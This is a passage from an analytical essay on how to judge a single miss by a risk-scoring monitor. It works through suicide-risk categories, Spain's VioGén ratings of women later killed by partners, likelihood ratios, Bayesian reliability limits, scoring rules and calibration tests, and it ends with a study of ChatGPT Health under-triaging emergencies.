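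Large and colleagues argue that a high-risk category is useful only if clinicians should do something for the patients in it that they should not do for the rest. About 95% of high-risk patients will not die by suicide, so a drastic measure such as compulsory admission would mostly be imposed on people who did not need it. A harmless and helpful measure, such as a prompt follow-up appointment, is hard to justify withholding from the other patients, because about half of the suicides occur among them.

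The case for keeping categories is that care is scarce. Suppose the imaginary clinic can offer intensive follow-up to only 2,170 patients. If it chooses the high-risk group, it reaches 112 of the 200 people who would otherwise die, compared with about 43 if it chooses at random. A clinic that can't treat everyone would still have to choose if the categories were abolished. Clinicians would probably do so less openly and with no record that anyone could check.

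Defenders can also point to gaps in the evidence. Large and colleagues found no studies that followed patients for less than a month, and none that tested clinicians' everyday informal judgements, so their results are weak evidence about whether a clinician can tell who is in immediate danger. Clinicians may also have prevented some suicides by treating the high-risk patients, which would make the ratings look less predictive than they were. Newer methods might do better. A machine-learning study of US Army patients reached an odds ratio of 22, but it chose 20 predictors from 421 candidates using only 68 suicides, so part of that result may be due to chance.

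These arguments support using a rating to decide who gets scarce extra help first, but not using a low rating as a reason to discharge someone or refuse ordinary care. The guidelines are mainly meant to end that second use.

### VioGén's ratings and the women who were killed

Spanish police face the same problem with VioGén, a tool used since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, an officer answers 35 questions about the relationship and the latest attack, and the software returns a risk level. Women with low ratings mainly get follow-up calls, those with higher ratings get police patrols, and those rated extreme get 24-hour protection. Officers can overrule the software but accept its rating about 95% of the time.

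The newspaper reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial agency published in most years from 2010 to 2022 and found ratings for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them negligible or low risk. About 83% of the 92,000 active cases at the time of the article had one of those two ratings.

| Rating | Share of active cases | Women killed | Women killed per 1% of cases |
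|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83% | 55 | 0.66 |
| Medium, high or extreme | 17% | 43 | 2.53 |

At face value, the figures show that women with higher ratings were killed at about 3.8 times the rate of the others. If the ratings had been worthless, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have had a negligible or low rating, because 83% of all cases did. So the tool did rank risk, but it still missed 56% of the killings. The higher-rated group was so much smaller that its rate would have had to be more than 4.9 times that of the others to account for most of the deaths.

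This calculation is only an illustration, because the deaths come from reports covering more than a decade, while the 83% comes from a single later date. If 90% of cases had one of the two lowest ratings in the earlier years, the ratio would be about 7, and if only 75% did, it would be 2.3. There were also so few deaths that chance alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 2.5 and 5.7.

Police protection also distorts the comparison. Each risk level triggers a set of police measures, as Spain's Ministerio de Igualdad explains, and these are meant to prevent deaths among the women with the highest ratings. If they prevented half of the killings in the higher-rated group, its rate without protection would have been about 7.6 times that of the lower-rated group. That is twice the ratio in the table, which would therefore understate how well VioGén ranked the women's risk.

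Spain's Interior Ministry, which runs VioGén, raises two further objections. Some of the women died more than a year after their first assessment, and some were killed by a different partner. Whether such deaths count as misses depends on what the rating was supposed to predict and for how long. VioGén was built to predict another attack of any kind, and the ministry's own figures suggest that this is common even in the lowest groups, with about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk reporting that they were harmed again. The 14% rate is high for a label that many people would find reassuring.

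The ministry could settle much of this by publishing its data. It knows of 247 women killed after a VioGén assessment, but declined to give The New York Times their ratings and has not let outsiders audit the algorithm.

### Two ways to quote the deaths

Public arguments about VioGén mostly use one half of the table at a time. In October 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of the tool. Partners or former partners had killed eight women in the region in 2025, and four of the women were in VioGén with a low rating. Miguel Ángel García Martín, a member of the regional government, concluded that the system's algorithms "do not work", according to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026). But VioGén had 12,851 active cases in the region, and if most of them had low ratings, as they do nationally, some deaths in that group would be expected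 even if the tool were useful.

The ministry's preferred figure has the opposite weakness. Only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who reported violence were killed after an assessment, but that mostly reflects how rare homicide is, and the figure would be nearly as low if VioGén had rated the women at random. Applying the shares from the table to the ministry's total suggests that about 2 in 10,000 women rated negligible or low were killed, compared with about 8 in 10,000 of those with higher ratings. These numbers are rough because they mix the same periods as before, but they show that even a higher rating is a poor guide to whether a particular woman will be killed.

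An expected total also doesn't excuse each miss within it. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched her in the face and choked her. VioGén gave her the lowest rating, negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record, and her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for its failure to measure the risk properly or protect her. The NICE guideline tells clinicians not to use risk ratings to withhold treatment, and the judge used one in much the same way to withhold protection.

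Lobna Hemid's low risk rating seems to have been based on poor information. She received it in January 2022, seven weeks before her husband killed her. The police recorded that she was tired during the interview and wanted to go home, and her neighbours said that the police had never questioned them. If fuller answers would have raised her score, bad input caused the miss, even if the number of deaths among low-rated women was no higher than a calibrated tool would predict.

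People who work with the ratings tend to defend them by pointing to limited resources. Francisco Javier Curto, a military police commander in Seville, told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day and that he could not protect every victim. Spain's public prosecutors also want to keep the police risk reports. In their annual report on 2025, they call these reports decisive for choosing effective protection, according to Infobae's *Fiscalía ve un "avance significativo" en uso de pulseras para maltratadores* (2026). Both positions can hold even if the tool misses most killings, as long as women with low ratings still get adequate protection.

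### What Spain has changed since 2024

The deaths in the newspaper's count occurred under an older version of VioGén. Much of the 2010–2022 evidence comes from before March 2019, when the police began also marking cases in which the aggressor seems especially likely to commit very serious or lethal violence. Baena (2026) reports in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas* that 14,046 of these cases were active at the end of August 2026, all rated medium risk or higher.

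A new platform, VioGén 2, followed in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). According to the trade union CCOO, the protocol removed the negligible level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. If the police simply moved the women rated negligible into the low group, this relabelled their files without changing the expected number of misses. The overall split has barely moved. By 31 October 2026, 89,541 of 106,992 active cases, or 83.7%, were rated low (Elia, 2026, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*).

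The questions are due for a larger revision. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reported that in January 2026, after a man in Málaga province killed a woman whom VioGén had rated low risk, the ministry promised to add new indicators that year, including attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, digital violence and threats to kill the children. Strangulation is relevant to judging the old tool because González Escarraman's husband had choked her before VioGén rated her risk negligible. If women who had been choked were killed more often than other women with the same rating, the tool was underestimating the risk to an identifiable group, and a correct overall total would have hidden the error.

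On 1 December the interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced that the new risk model was coming soon, but his ministry told RTVE that it was still in development (*Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad*, 2026). *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry is preparing the model after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings. Grande-Marlaska belongs to a caretaker government, so the next government will have to introduce the model.

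With 83.7% of cases rated low, the new model would have to distinguish high-risk from low-risk women much more sharply to catch most of the killings. Leaving aside the effect of protection, the homicide rate among women with higher ratings would need to be more than five times the rate among those rated low, and about twenty times to catch 80% of the killings. The ministry could also catch more by rating more women medium, but each of them would need protection, and the Madrid government says the region already has only about one protection officer for every 100 women.

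## How much evidence a single miss carries

An operator can add up a monitor's low scores to estimate how many misses to expect, but the estimate is only as accurate as the scores, and someone who has just seen a miss has reason to doubt them. Suppose the operator says that 2 in 10,000 of the cases rated low-risk turn out serious, and a critic thinks the real rate is ten times that. Then a low-risk case turns out serious. This can happen at either rate, so the miss refutes neither. It is evidence for one rate over the other only to the extent that it was more likely under that rate.

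### One miss and two rates

The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a single miss carries. Here it is the probability of what happened if the critic is right, divided by the probability of what happened if the operator is right. A ratio of 10 favours the critic by ten to one, and a ratio of 1 favours neither side.

Suppose somebody followed up N low-risk cases, meaning that they found out how every one of them ended, and exactly one was serious. When many unrelated cases each have a small chance of being serious, the number of serious ones closely follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly one is λ × exp(−λ), where exp(−λ) is the chance of none at all. The expected number is 0.0002N at the operator's rate and 0.002N at the critic's, so:

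Likelihood ratio = [0.002N × exp(−0.002N)] ÷ [0.0002N × exp(−0.0002N)] = 10 × exp(−0.0018N)

The factor of 10 comes from the miss, which is ten times as likely at the critic's rate as at the operator's. The rest comes from the cases that ended harmlessly. Each had a 99.98% chance of ending that way at the operator's rate and a 99.80% chance at the critic's, a small difference that compounds over thousands of cases.

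| Cases followed up | Misses expected at 2 in 10,000 | Misses expected at 20 in 10,000 | Likelihood ratio for the worse rate | Chance the critic is right, if it was 5% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.006% |

The last column multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio. A chance of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which become 8.4 to 19 after one miss in 100 cases.

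The same miss therefore supports the critic in the top row, hardly matters in the middle row, and strongly supports the operator in the bottom row, where the critic's rate should have produced about ten misses. A single miss favors the critic below about 1,280 cases and the operator above that. If a journalist reports the miss without the number of cases, readers can't tell which side it supports.

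A rate ten times worse than the operator's claim is a somewhat arbitrary comparison, and another rate can make the miss look more damning, but how much more depends on the number of cases. The rate that best fits one miss in N cases is 1 in N. After one miss in 100 cases, the evidence favours a rate of 1% over the operator's claim by about 19 to 1. After one in 1,000, it favours the best-fitting rate by only 2.2 to 1, and after one in 5,000 the best-fitting rate is the one the operator claims. More misses would change this quickly, because each one multiplies the ratio for the tenfold rate by another 10. Three misses in 1,000 cases would favour the tenfold rate by about 165 to 1.

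### How high the rate could still be

Sometimes people have no rival rate in mind and want to know how high the false omission rate could be, given the record so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for surgeons who report no complications. If a complication has not happened in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

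The 3 comes from the Poisson formula. If λ is the expected number of misses, the chance of seeing none is exp(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 3.0. At any rate above 3/n, a record with no misses would therefore have had less than a 5% chance. After one miss, the relevant chance is that of seeing one or none, exp(−λ) × (1 + λ). This falls to 5% when λ is 4.74, so the limit is about 4.7/n.

| Cases followed up | Upper limit after no misses | Upper limit after one miss |
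|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.095% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.032% |

One miss raises the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate by 58%, whatever the number of cases. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 2 in 10,000, an operator needs to follow up about 15,000 cases if it finds no misses, or about 23,700 if it finds one, which is 8,700 more. An operator that had followed up only 1,000 cases never had the evidence for that claim, because its upper limit was already 30 in 10,000 before the miss. People may notice this only because they checked after the miss.

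These limits are easy to misuse. After one miss in 1,000 cases, someone who treats the 0.47% limit as an estimate will plan for nearly five times the observed miss rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several such limits together makes the result even more pessimistic, so it proposes a formula for an estimate instead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) raises a similar objection and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

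The limit also depends on when the counting stopped. The figure of 4.7/n assumes that the operator chose n in advance. If the operator instead counted until the first miss, the limit is only about 3/n, because it then depends on the chance of going that long without a miss. Decision Science News tried another stopping point, halfway to the first defect, and almost all of the upper limits were above the true rate, when about 95% of them should be. The likelihood ratio, by contrast, is the same whether the operator fixed n in advance or stopped at the first miss.

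### "Never misses" and "seldom misses"

Bayesian updating gives an estimate of the miss rate as well as a limit on it. It starts from a prior, which is how plausible each possible rate seemed before anyone counted, and revises it with the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, in which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. With that prior, the estimated miss rate after k misses in n cases is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

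*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in an example from BMW's work on self-driving cars. Three sensors each encounter 1,000 pedestrians. The first misses none, the second one and the third two, so their estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The first miss doubles the estimate, but only from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

A single miss disproves the claim that a system never misses. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, compares the hypothesis that something always succeeds with an alternative that gives every success rate equal weight. After n successes and no failures, the evidence favours "always" by n + 1 to 1. After one failure the ratio is zero, however large n is. Someone who started at even odds and saw 1,000 successes in a row would be 99.9% sure that the monitor never misses, and one miss would reduce that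 to 0%.

A single miss disproves the claim that a monitor never misses a serious case, but it barely changes the probability that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100. Starting from a uniform prior on the miss rate, that probability is 99.996% after 1,000 serious cases without a miss and 99.95% after 1,000 with one miss. The two claims can sound almost alike in conversation, and a salesperson may go from saying "seldom" to saying "never" without thinking about it.

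The uniform prior works badly for a stricter claim, such as a rate below 2 in 10,000. It gives that claim only a 0.02% chance at the start, because such rates make up only 0.02% of the range from 0% to 100%. After one miss in 1,000 cases, the chance is 1.8%, compared with 18% after no misses. Both figures are low mainly because the starting chance was so low.

An operator with a track record should start from that instead. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use a prior that works as if the observer had already seen a failures in b hours of running. After x more failures in t more hours, the estimated rate is (a + x) ÷ (b + t). The formula works the same way for cases as for hours. Suppose the monitor's earlier record is worth one miss in 5,000 cases:

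| New evidence | Estimated rate, starting from 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One miss in 1,000 cases | 3.3 in 10,000 |
| One miss in 5,000 cases | 2 in 10,000 |
| One miss in 10,000 cases | 1.3 in 10,000 |

In the bottom row, the monitor has missed a serious case, but its estimated miss rate has gone down. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a few failures over a long time will lower the estimate. A single miss raises it only if the miss came sooner than expected from the earlier rate.

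The more cases an operator has already followed up, the less one new miss changes the estimated miss rate. If the operator had followed up 95,000 cases and found 20 misses, one more in the next 1,000 would raise the estimate only from 2.1 to 2.2 in 10,000. An operator could exploit this by claiming a long, excellent record that nobody else can inspect, so the prior should count only evidence that an outsider could check.

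### The stricter view from safety engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft controls or reactor shutdown systems treat a single failure much more severely. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. An observer with no prior belief who has watched software run for t hours without failing can give it only an even chance of running for another t. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours, they would first need to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Confidence that software meets the requirement therefore has to come almost entirely from beliefs about how well the developers designed and built it, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can usually justify beliefs that strong.

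One early failure can then discredit the claim. The chance of the software failing once in its first 1,000 hours is one in a million at the claimed rate but 37% at a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours, a likelihood ratio of about 370,000. Someone who had been 99.9% sure of the claim would now give it a probability of about 0.3%.

The arithmetic is the same for the aircraft as for the monitor, but the results differ because the monitor's operator predicts about one miss in every 5,000 low-risk cases, while the aircraft's maker predicts no failure during any test it could feasibly run. Littlewood and Strigini later wrote that they had never meant to set a single numerical limit on what testing can show. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) says the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

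*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a cautious way to handle the prior, which engineers now call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that a system meets its target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim under test.

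Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 10.9 fatal events per billion miles in 2013. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than that, and wants 95% confidence that its rate of fatal events is below 4.12 per billion miles. The table shows how far the car must drive to give the assessor that confidence. The paper gives the distances with one fatality, and those with none follow from the same formulas.

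| | No fatality | One fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.73 billion miles | 1.15 billion miles |
| Conservative prior, 90% sure of the target | 0.19 billion miles | 3.88 billion miles |

The assessor's confidence in the car greatly reduces the driving required if there is no fatality, but makes it about 20 times longer if there is one. This is because being 90% sure that the car meets its target is compatible with thinking it almost perfect, and the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% on that possibility. An almost perfect car would practically never kill anyone, so a fatality is strong evidence against what the assessor had believed.

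Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that blames the fatality on bad luck and asks to keep testing. As the car's clean record before the fatality gets longer, the extra distance needed to restore the old claim approaches 1 divided by the target rate per mile, or about 9.2 billion miles.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) examines software that must respond correctly each time another system calls on it. An assessor who starts from a uniform prior needs to see 4,602 successes in a row to conclude that the software has a 99% chance of getting the next 46 calls right. If the software fails once, the assessor needs to see 9,229 calls in total. Under some conservative priors, no number of later successes is enough after one failure. Any failure also rules out the possibility that the software is free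 of faults, which may have been most of the reason for trusting it.

This can seem an absurdly harsh way to judge software that has succeeded thousands of times, but Salako and Muhammad reply that the method is only as harsh as the assessor's limited evidence allows. Their reply is convincing for a reactor, which a regulator can keep off by refusing approval. It is weaker for a monitor that screens conversations, because switching the monitor off would catch nobody, and its operator expected misses from the start. The strict view suits any part of a monitor that somebody has promised will always work, such as a rule that sends every message containing a certain phrase to a reviewer.

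### What a confident miss costs

The monitor might have given the missed case a score of 1%, or a score of 0.02%. Most people feel that the lower score was the worse mistake, and scoring rules put a number on how much worse. A scoring rule charges a forecaster for each stated probability once the outcome is known. Forecasters mostly use two of them:

- The *log score* charges minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened.
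- The *Brier score* charges the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a serious case and 0 for a harmless one.

| Stated probability | Log score if serious | Brier score if serious | Log score if harmless | Brier score if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 8.5 | 0.9996 | 0.0002 | 0.00000004 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The log score penalizes the more confident miss almost twice as heavily, while the Brier score penalizes it only 2% more. Yet both rules are *proper*, meaning a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

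In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues for the log score using the example of an event that happens once in 1,000 times. One forecaster says it will never happen and another says it happens once in 400 times. The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher because their forecast is closer to the true probability in absolute terms. Jewson thinks this is plainly wrong, because the first forecaster called a possible event impossible, while the second only somewhat overestimated its probability.

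The monitor's scores can produce the same disagreement. If 0.4% of a group of cases turn out serious, a score of 0.02% is too low by a factor of 20 and a score of 1% is too high by a factor of 2.5. The log score ranks 1% as better, while the Brier score narrowly ranks 0.02% as better. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, explain that the log score responds to relative differences and the Brier score to absolute ones. They suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems better, since overconfidence in those systems can lead to deaths. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also favours the log score for rare events, because it is more sensitive to small probabilities.

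The best argument for the Brier score is that its penalty for a single case never exceeds 1. The log score's penalty has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a forecaster said 0% and the event happened. One clerical error, such as a harmless case recorded as serious, could then ruin the score of an otherwise excellent system. Serafini and colleagues note that a few observations can unduly influence measures of this kind. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) warns that players who lose enormous numbers of points a few times may overreact. A monitor's developers might similarly raise every low score after one heavily penalized miss, which would make the scores less accurate.

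When a case can only be serious or harmless, the log score and the Brier score both depend only on the probability given to what happened, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the log score as essentially the only proper rule with this property, which is another common argument for using it. That argument applies only when a forecast covers three or more outcomes.

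The log score is better than the Brier score for a monitor that has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10,000, because the Brier score barely differs between the two. Anyone who uses the log score should check that their conclusion still holds when they leave out the case with the largest penalty.

Neither penalty shows by itself that the monitor is faulty. A calibrated monitor that gives scores of 0.0002 will receive a penalty of 8.5 about once in every 5,000 such cases. The penalty becomes evidence when compared with that of a rival forecast. A system that had given the missed case 0.002 would have received a penalty of 6.2, and the difference of 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The log score therefore contains the same likelihood ratio as before, and the harmless cases again shift the comparison back towards the lower forecast.

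### Why people are looking at this case

The calculations so far have assumed that somebody followed up N cases and then found a miss, but usually people look at a case because it was a miss. Reporters wrote about Stefany González Escarraman because her husband killed her after VioGén had rated her risk negligible, and nobody writes about the women with that rating who came to no harm. If people examine a case because it was a miss, it was certain to be a miss, whatever the system's true miss rate.

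Such a case still shows that the system produced at least one miss. How much that says depends on how many chances the system had:

| Low-risk cases | Ratio for the tenfold rate if exactly one was a miss | Ratio if all anyone knows is that there was a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 1.6 |
| 20,000 | practically 0 | 1.02 |

In the last column, the ratio falls to 1 as the pool grows, because a large pool will contain a miss at either rate. The monitor's pool has nearly 95,000 cases, so learning that it missed someone is no evidence about which rate is right. The miss doesn't support the operator either, since nobody has shown that the other cases ended well.

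Choosing the most shocking miss makes this worse. The monitor's pool should contain about seven misses scored at 0.01%, and the chance of at least one is 99.9%. Someone who searches the misses for the lowest score will almost always find one of these, even though the scores are correct.

The public also hears about the worst systems among many. Among 200 sound monitors, each with 1,000 followed-up cases and a true miss rate of 2 in 10,000, about 36 will have missed at least one case, and three or four will have missed two or more. Two misses in 1,000 cases favour a rate ten times as high by about 17 to 1, so those three or four will look bad through luck alone. Their operators would be right to blame luck, but they should expect people to want evidence. Counting the misses in the next few thousand cases, which nobody chose for their outcomes, would show whether it was luck.

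Operators can abuse this argument, because every miss that becomes public is a selected one. Selection makes a case weaker evidence of how often the system misses, but it doesn't affect what investigators learn from the details of the case, such as whether the police had recorded that a woman's husband had choked her. If an operator has followed up every case its system rated low-risk, the full count of misses is good evidence about that system, whatever prompted the follow-up.

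### When one miss is strong evidence

A single miss can still be damning in three situations. (How terrible the outcome was is a separate matter, which affects how much a miss should cost and not how likely it was.)

A single miss can be strong evidence against a risk score near zero. Suppose a monitor gave 1,000 cases a score of one in a million, and one of them turned out serious. If the scores were accurate, the expected number of serious cases would be 0.001. A true risk of one in 1,000 would make one serious case about 370 times more likely. The number of cases matters, because among ten million cases with that score, we would expect about ten serious ones even if the score were accurate.

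Tiny scores often come from multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards. In the BMW example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect the pedestrian. Werling and colleagues assume that the sensors fail independently and get a combined failure rate of about 1 in 91,000. If the combined system missed one pedestrian in 1,000, that would favour a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 91,000 by about 34 to 1, and independence would be the first assumption to doubt. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such assumptions fail for software because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. Similarly, a threat phrased as a joke might get past a classifier, a keyword filter and a tired reviewer for the same reason.

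If the system was built to catch the type of case it missed, the relevant denominator is the number of serious cases of that type, which may be small. The imaginary monitor misses one serious case in five overall, so one more miss is hardly surprising. But suppose its makers say it catches 99.5% of explicit statements of a suicide plan, and a critic thinks the figure is 80%. The chance of missing such a statement is 0.5% if the makers are right and 20% if the critic is, so a single miss favours the critic by 40 to 1. The monitor would have to catch about 17 similar statements to cancel this out.

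The shooting at Antioch High School would be a miss of this type if the recording showed the gun in plain view of a camera running Omnilert's software.

**A single miss carries much weight only if its cause will recur.** Suppose the monitor missed a threat because it reads only the first 2,000 words of a conversation. It will miss every other threat made after that point. Thousands of follow-ups that found no harm can't outweigh this miss, because they don't show how the monitor treats late threats. Almost any miss can look explicable afterwards, so an investigator first has to confirm the cause by showing that other cases with the same feature also get scores that are too low.

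The Poisson calculation doesn't hold here because it assumes the cases are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe how failures can cluster when software receives a run of similar inputs that it handles badly. Such software can pass many tests in a row even though its true failure rate is high. In the most extreme version of their model, every result repeats the one before it, so 10,000 successes provide no more evidence than one. A real monitor will fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. An operator that cites 5,000 harmless follow-ups after a miss should therefore be able to say how many of them resembled the missed case.

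## Systematic miscalibration and how to test for it

When the cause of a miss recurs, the cases it affects turn out to be serious more often than their scores imply. Statisticians call a repeatable gap like this systematic miscalibration. It can affect all scores, mainly extreme scores, one group of people, or only recent cases. A system can pass a test for one of these faults and fail a test for another, so an investigator needs several tests.

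### Scores that are too low or too extreme

The simplest test is to divide the number of serious cases by the sum of the scores. A ratio of 1 means the total is right, and a ratio above 1 means the scores are too low on the whole. The ratio is 10 for System B, whose scores were all ten times too low, and 1.23 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this ratio. Suppose a System D scores the same 1,000 cases as Systems A, B and C:

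| | 900 ordinary cases | 100 worrying cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1% | 38.1% | |
| Serious cases expected | 0.9 | 38.1 | 39 |
| Serious cases observed | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 10 | 0.79 | 1 |

System D predicts the total number of cases correctly, but its low scores are far too low and its high scores are too high. Anyone who relies on its low-risk labels will see ten times as many misses as the scores predict.

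The usual test for this fault is the *calibration slope*. It works with log odds, which are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and fits a straight line to the outcomes:

Log odds of a serious outcome = a + b × log odds of the score

The slope is b, and a calibrated system has a slope of 1 and an a of 0. For System D, the true log odds of the two groups are −4.60 and −0.85, which are 3.75 apart. Its scores put them at −6.91 and −0.49, or 6.42 apart, so the slope is 3.75 ÷ 6.42, or 0.58. A slope below 1 means the scores are too spread out, which often happens when developers fit a model too closely to a small set of past cases. A slope above 1 means the scores are too close together. System B has a slope of 1.09, which is close to 1 even though every score is ten times too low, so the slope can't replace the ratio either.

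Both tests also cover the flagged cases, where most of the serious ones are, and a good result there can hide an error among the lowest scores. After a miss, the low-risk pool needs a test of its own. The imaginary monitor expected 20 misses in its pool, spread over three scores. Suppose the operator follows up every case and finds this:

| Score | Cases | Misses expected | Misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
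| 0.01% | 70,000 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.04% | 20,000 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 4,925 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 94,925 | 20 | 20 |

The total is exactly right, but cases with the lowest score turned out serious twice as often as predicted. If the scores were accurate, there would be only a 1.3% chance of 14 or more misses in that row. This also affects the repair, because an operator who lowers the threshold to 0.1% would flag another 4,925 cases and catch only two of the 20.

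### Subgroups and drift

A good average can also hide a group whose scores are too low. Suppose 5,000 cases in the pool are conversations in a language for which the developers had little data. Based on their scores, we would expect one miss, but there are six. The other 89,925 cases have 14 misses, when we would expect 19. The total still matches the expected 20, but calculating the same ratio for the group alone reveals the fault. When one miss is expected, the chance of six or more is about 0.06%.

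An operator who checks many groups will find some that look bad by luck. Among 50 groups with accurate scores, two or three could fail a test that a sound system fails 5% of the time. Listing the groups before looking at the outcomes helps. The details of a missed case can suggest groups to include, such as the women in VioGén whose partners had choked them. If the operator adds a group because of one missed case, they should leave that case out when testing the group, since it was certain to be a miss.

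Drift means that scores that used to be accurate no longer are. The serious outcome may have become more common, people may have changed how they write, or a supplier may have updated the software. An operator can test for drift by calculating the ratio of actual to expected misses separately for each period. If a monitor's scores imply 20 misses a month and the true rate rises to 25, one month of data is unlikely to reveal the change, because a well-calibrated monitor would have 25 or more misses in about 16% of months. After six months the operator would have about 150 misses where 120 were expected, and a well-calibrated monitor would reach 150 only 0.5% of the time.

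A running total since launch would hide the same change. If the six bad months followed five accurate years, the total would be 1,350 misses against 1,320 expected, a ratio of 1.02. Reacting to every bad month would be the opposite mistake, since a sound monitor will have several over the years. Checking recent periods of a fixed length, chosen in advance, is a reasonable compromise. This works poorly for scores like QRISK3's, because it takes ten years to learn whether a ten-year risk was right.

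### When the ratio is the same but the evidence is not

All of these tests end by comparing two counts, which is unreliable when the counts are small. Each row below has 50% more misses than expected.

| Misses expected | Misses observed | Chance of at least that many if the scores are right | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.3 to 4.4 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.02 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
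| 200 | 300 | less than one in a billion | 1.3 to 1.7 |

Missing three cases when two misses were expected is within ordinary chance variation. Missing 30 when 20 were expected is a reason to investigate, because a well-calibrated system would do this badly or worse only about 2% of the time. That 2% is not the probability that the system is well calibrated.

Small counts also make it easy to overlook a real fault. Suppose an operator investigates only when a sound system would have less than a 5% chance of producing at least that many misses. With 20 misses expected, the threshold is 29. If the true risk is 50% higher than the scores imply, the count will reach that threshold about 60% of the time. With two misses expected, the threshold is six, and the same fault will trigger an investigation only 8% of the time. A report of "no significant miscalibration" after a handful of misses therefore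 gives very little reassurance, and the confidence interval would be much more informative.

These probabilities assume that the cases are unrelated. Suppose 11 of the 30 misses were copies of one message that got past the monitor for the same reason. That would leave 20 separate failures, and no evidence that the other scores are too low. The 11 copies still count as misses and are good evidence of one particular weakness, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the system.

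Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of cases. If n cases come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, then:

Effective number of cases = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Every case counts in full when ρ is 0, while each cluster counts as one case when ρ is 1, however many cases it contains.

### ChatGPT Health and its four emergency vignettes

Clustering is central to a dispute about ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it between 9 and 11 January. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They tried each of these 60 written cases, or vignettes, in 16 variants,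 which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family made misleading remarks, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care.

For each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had already decided the right answer. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D, an error doctors call under-triage.

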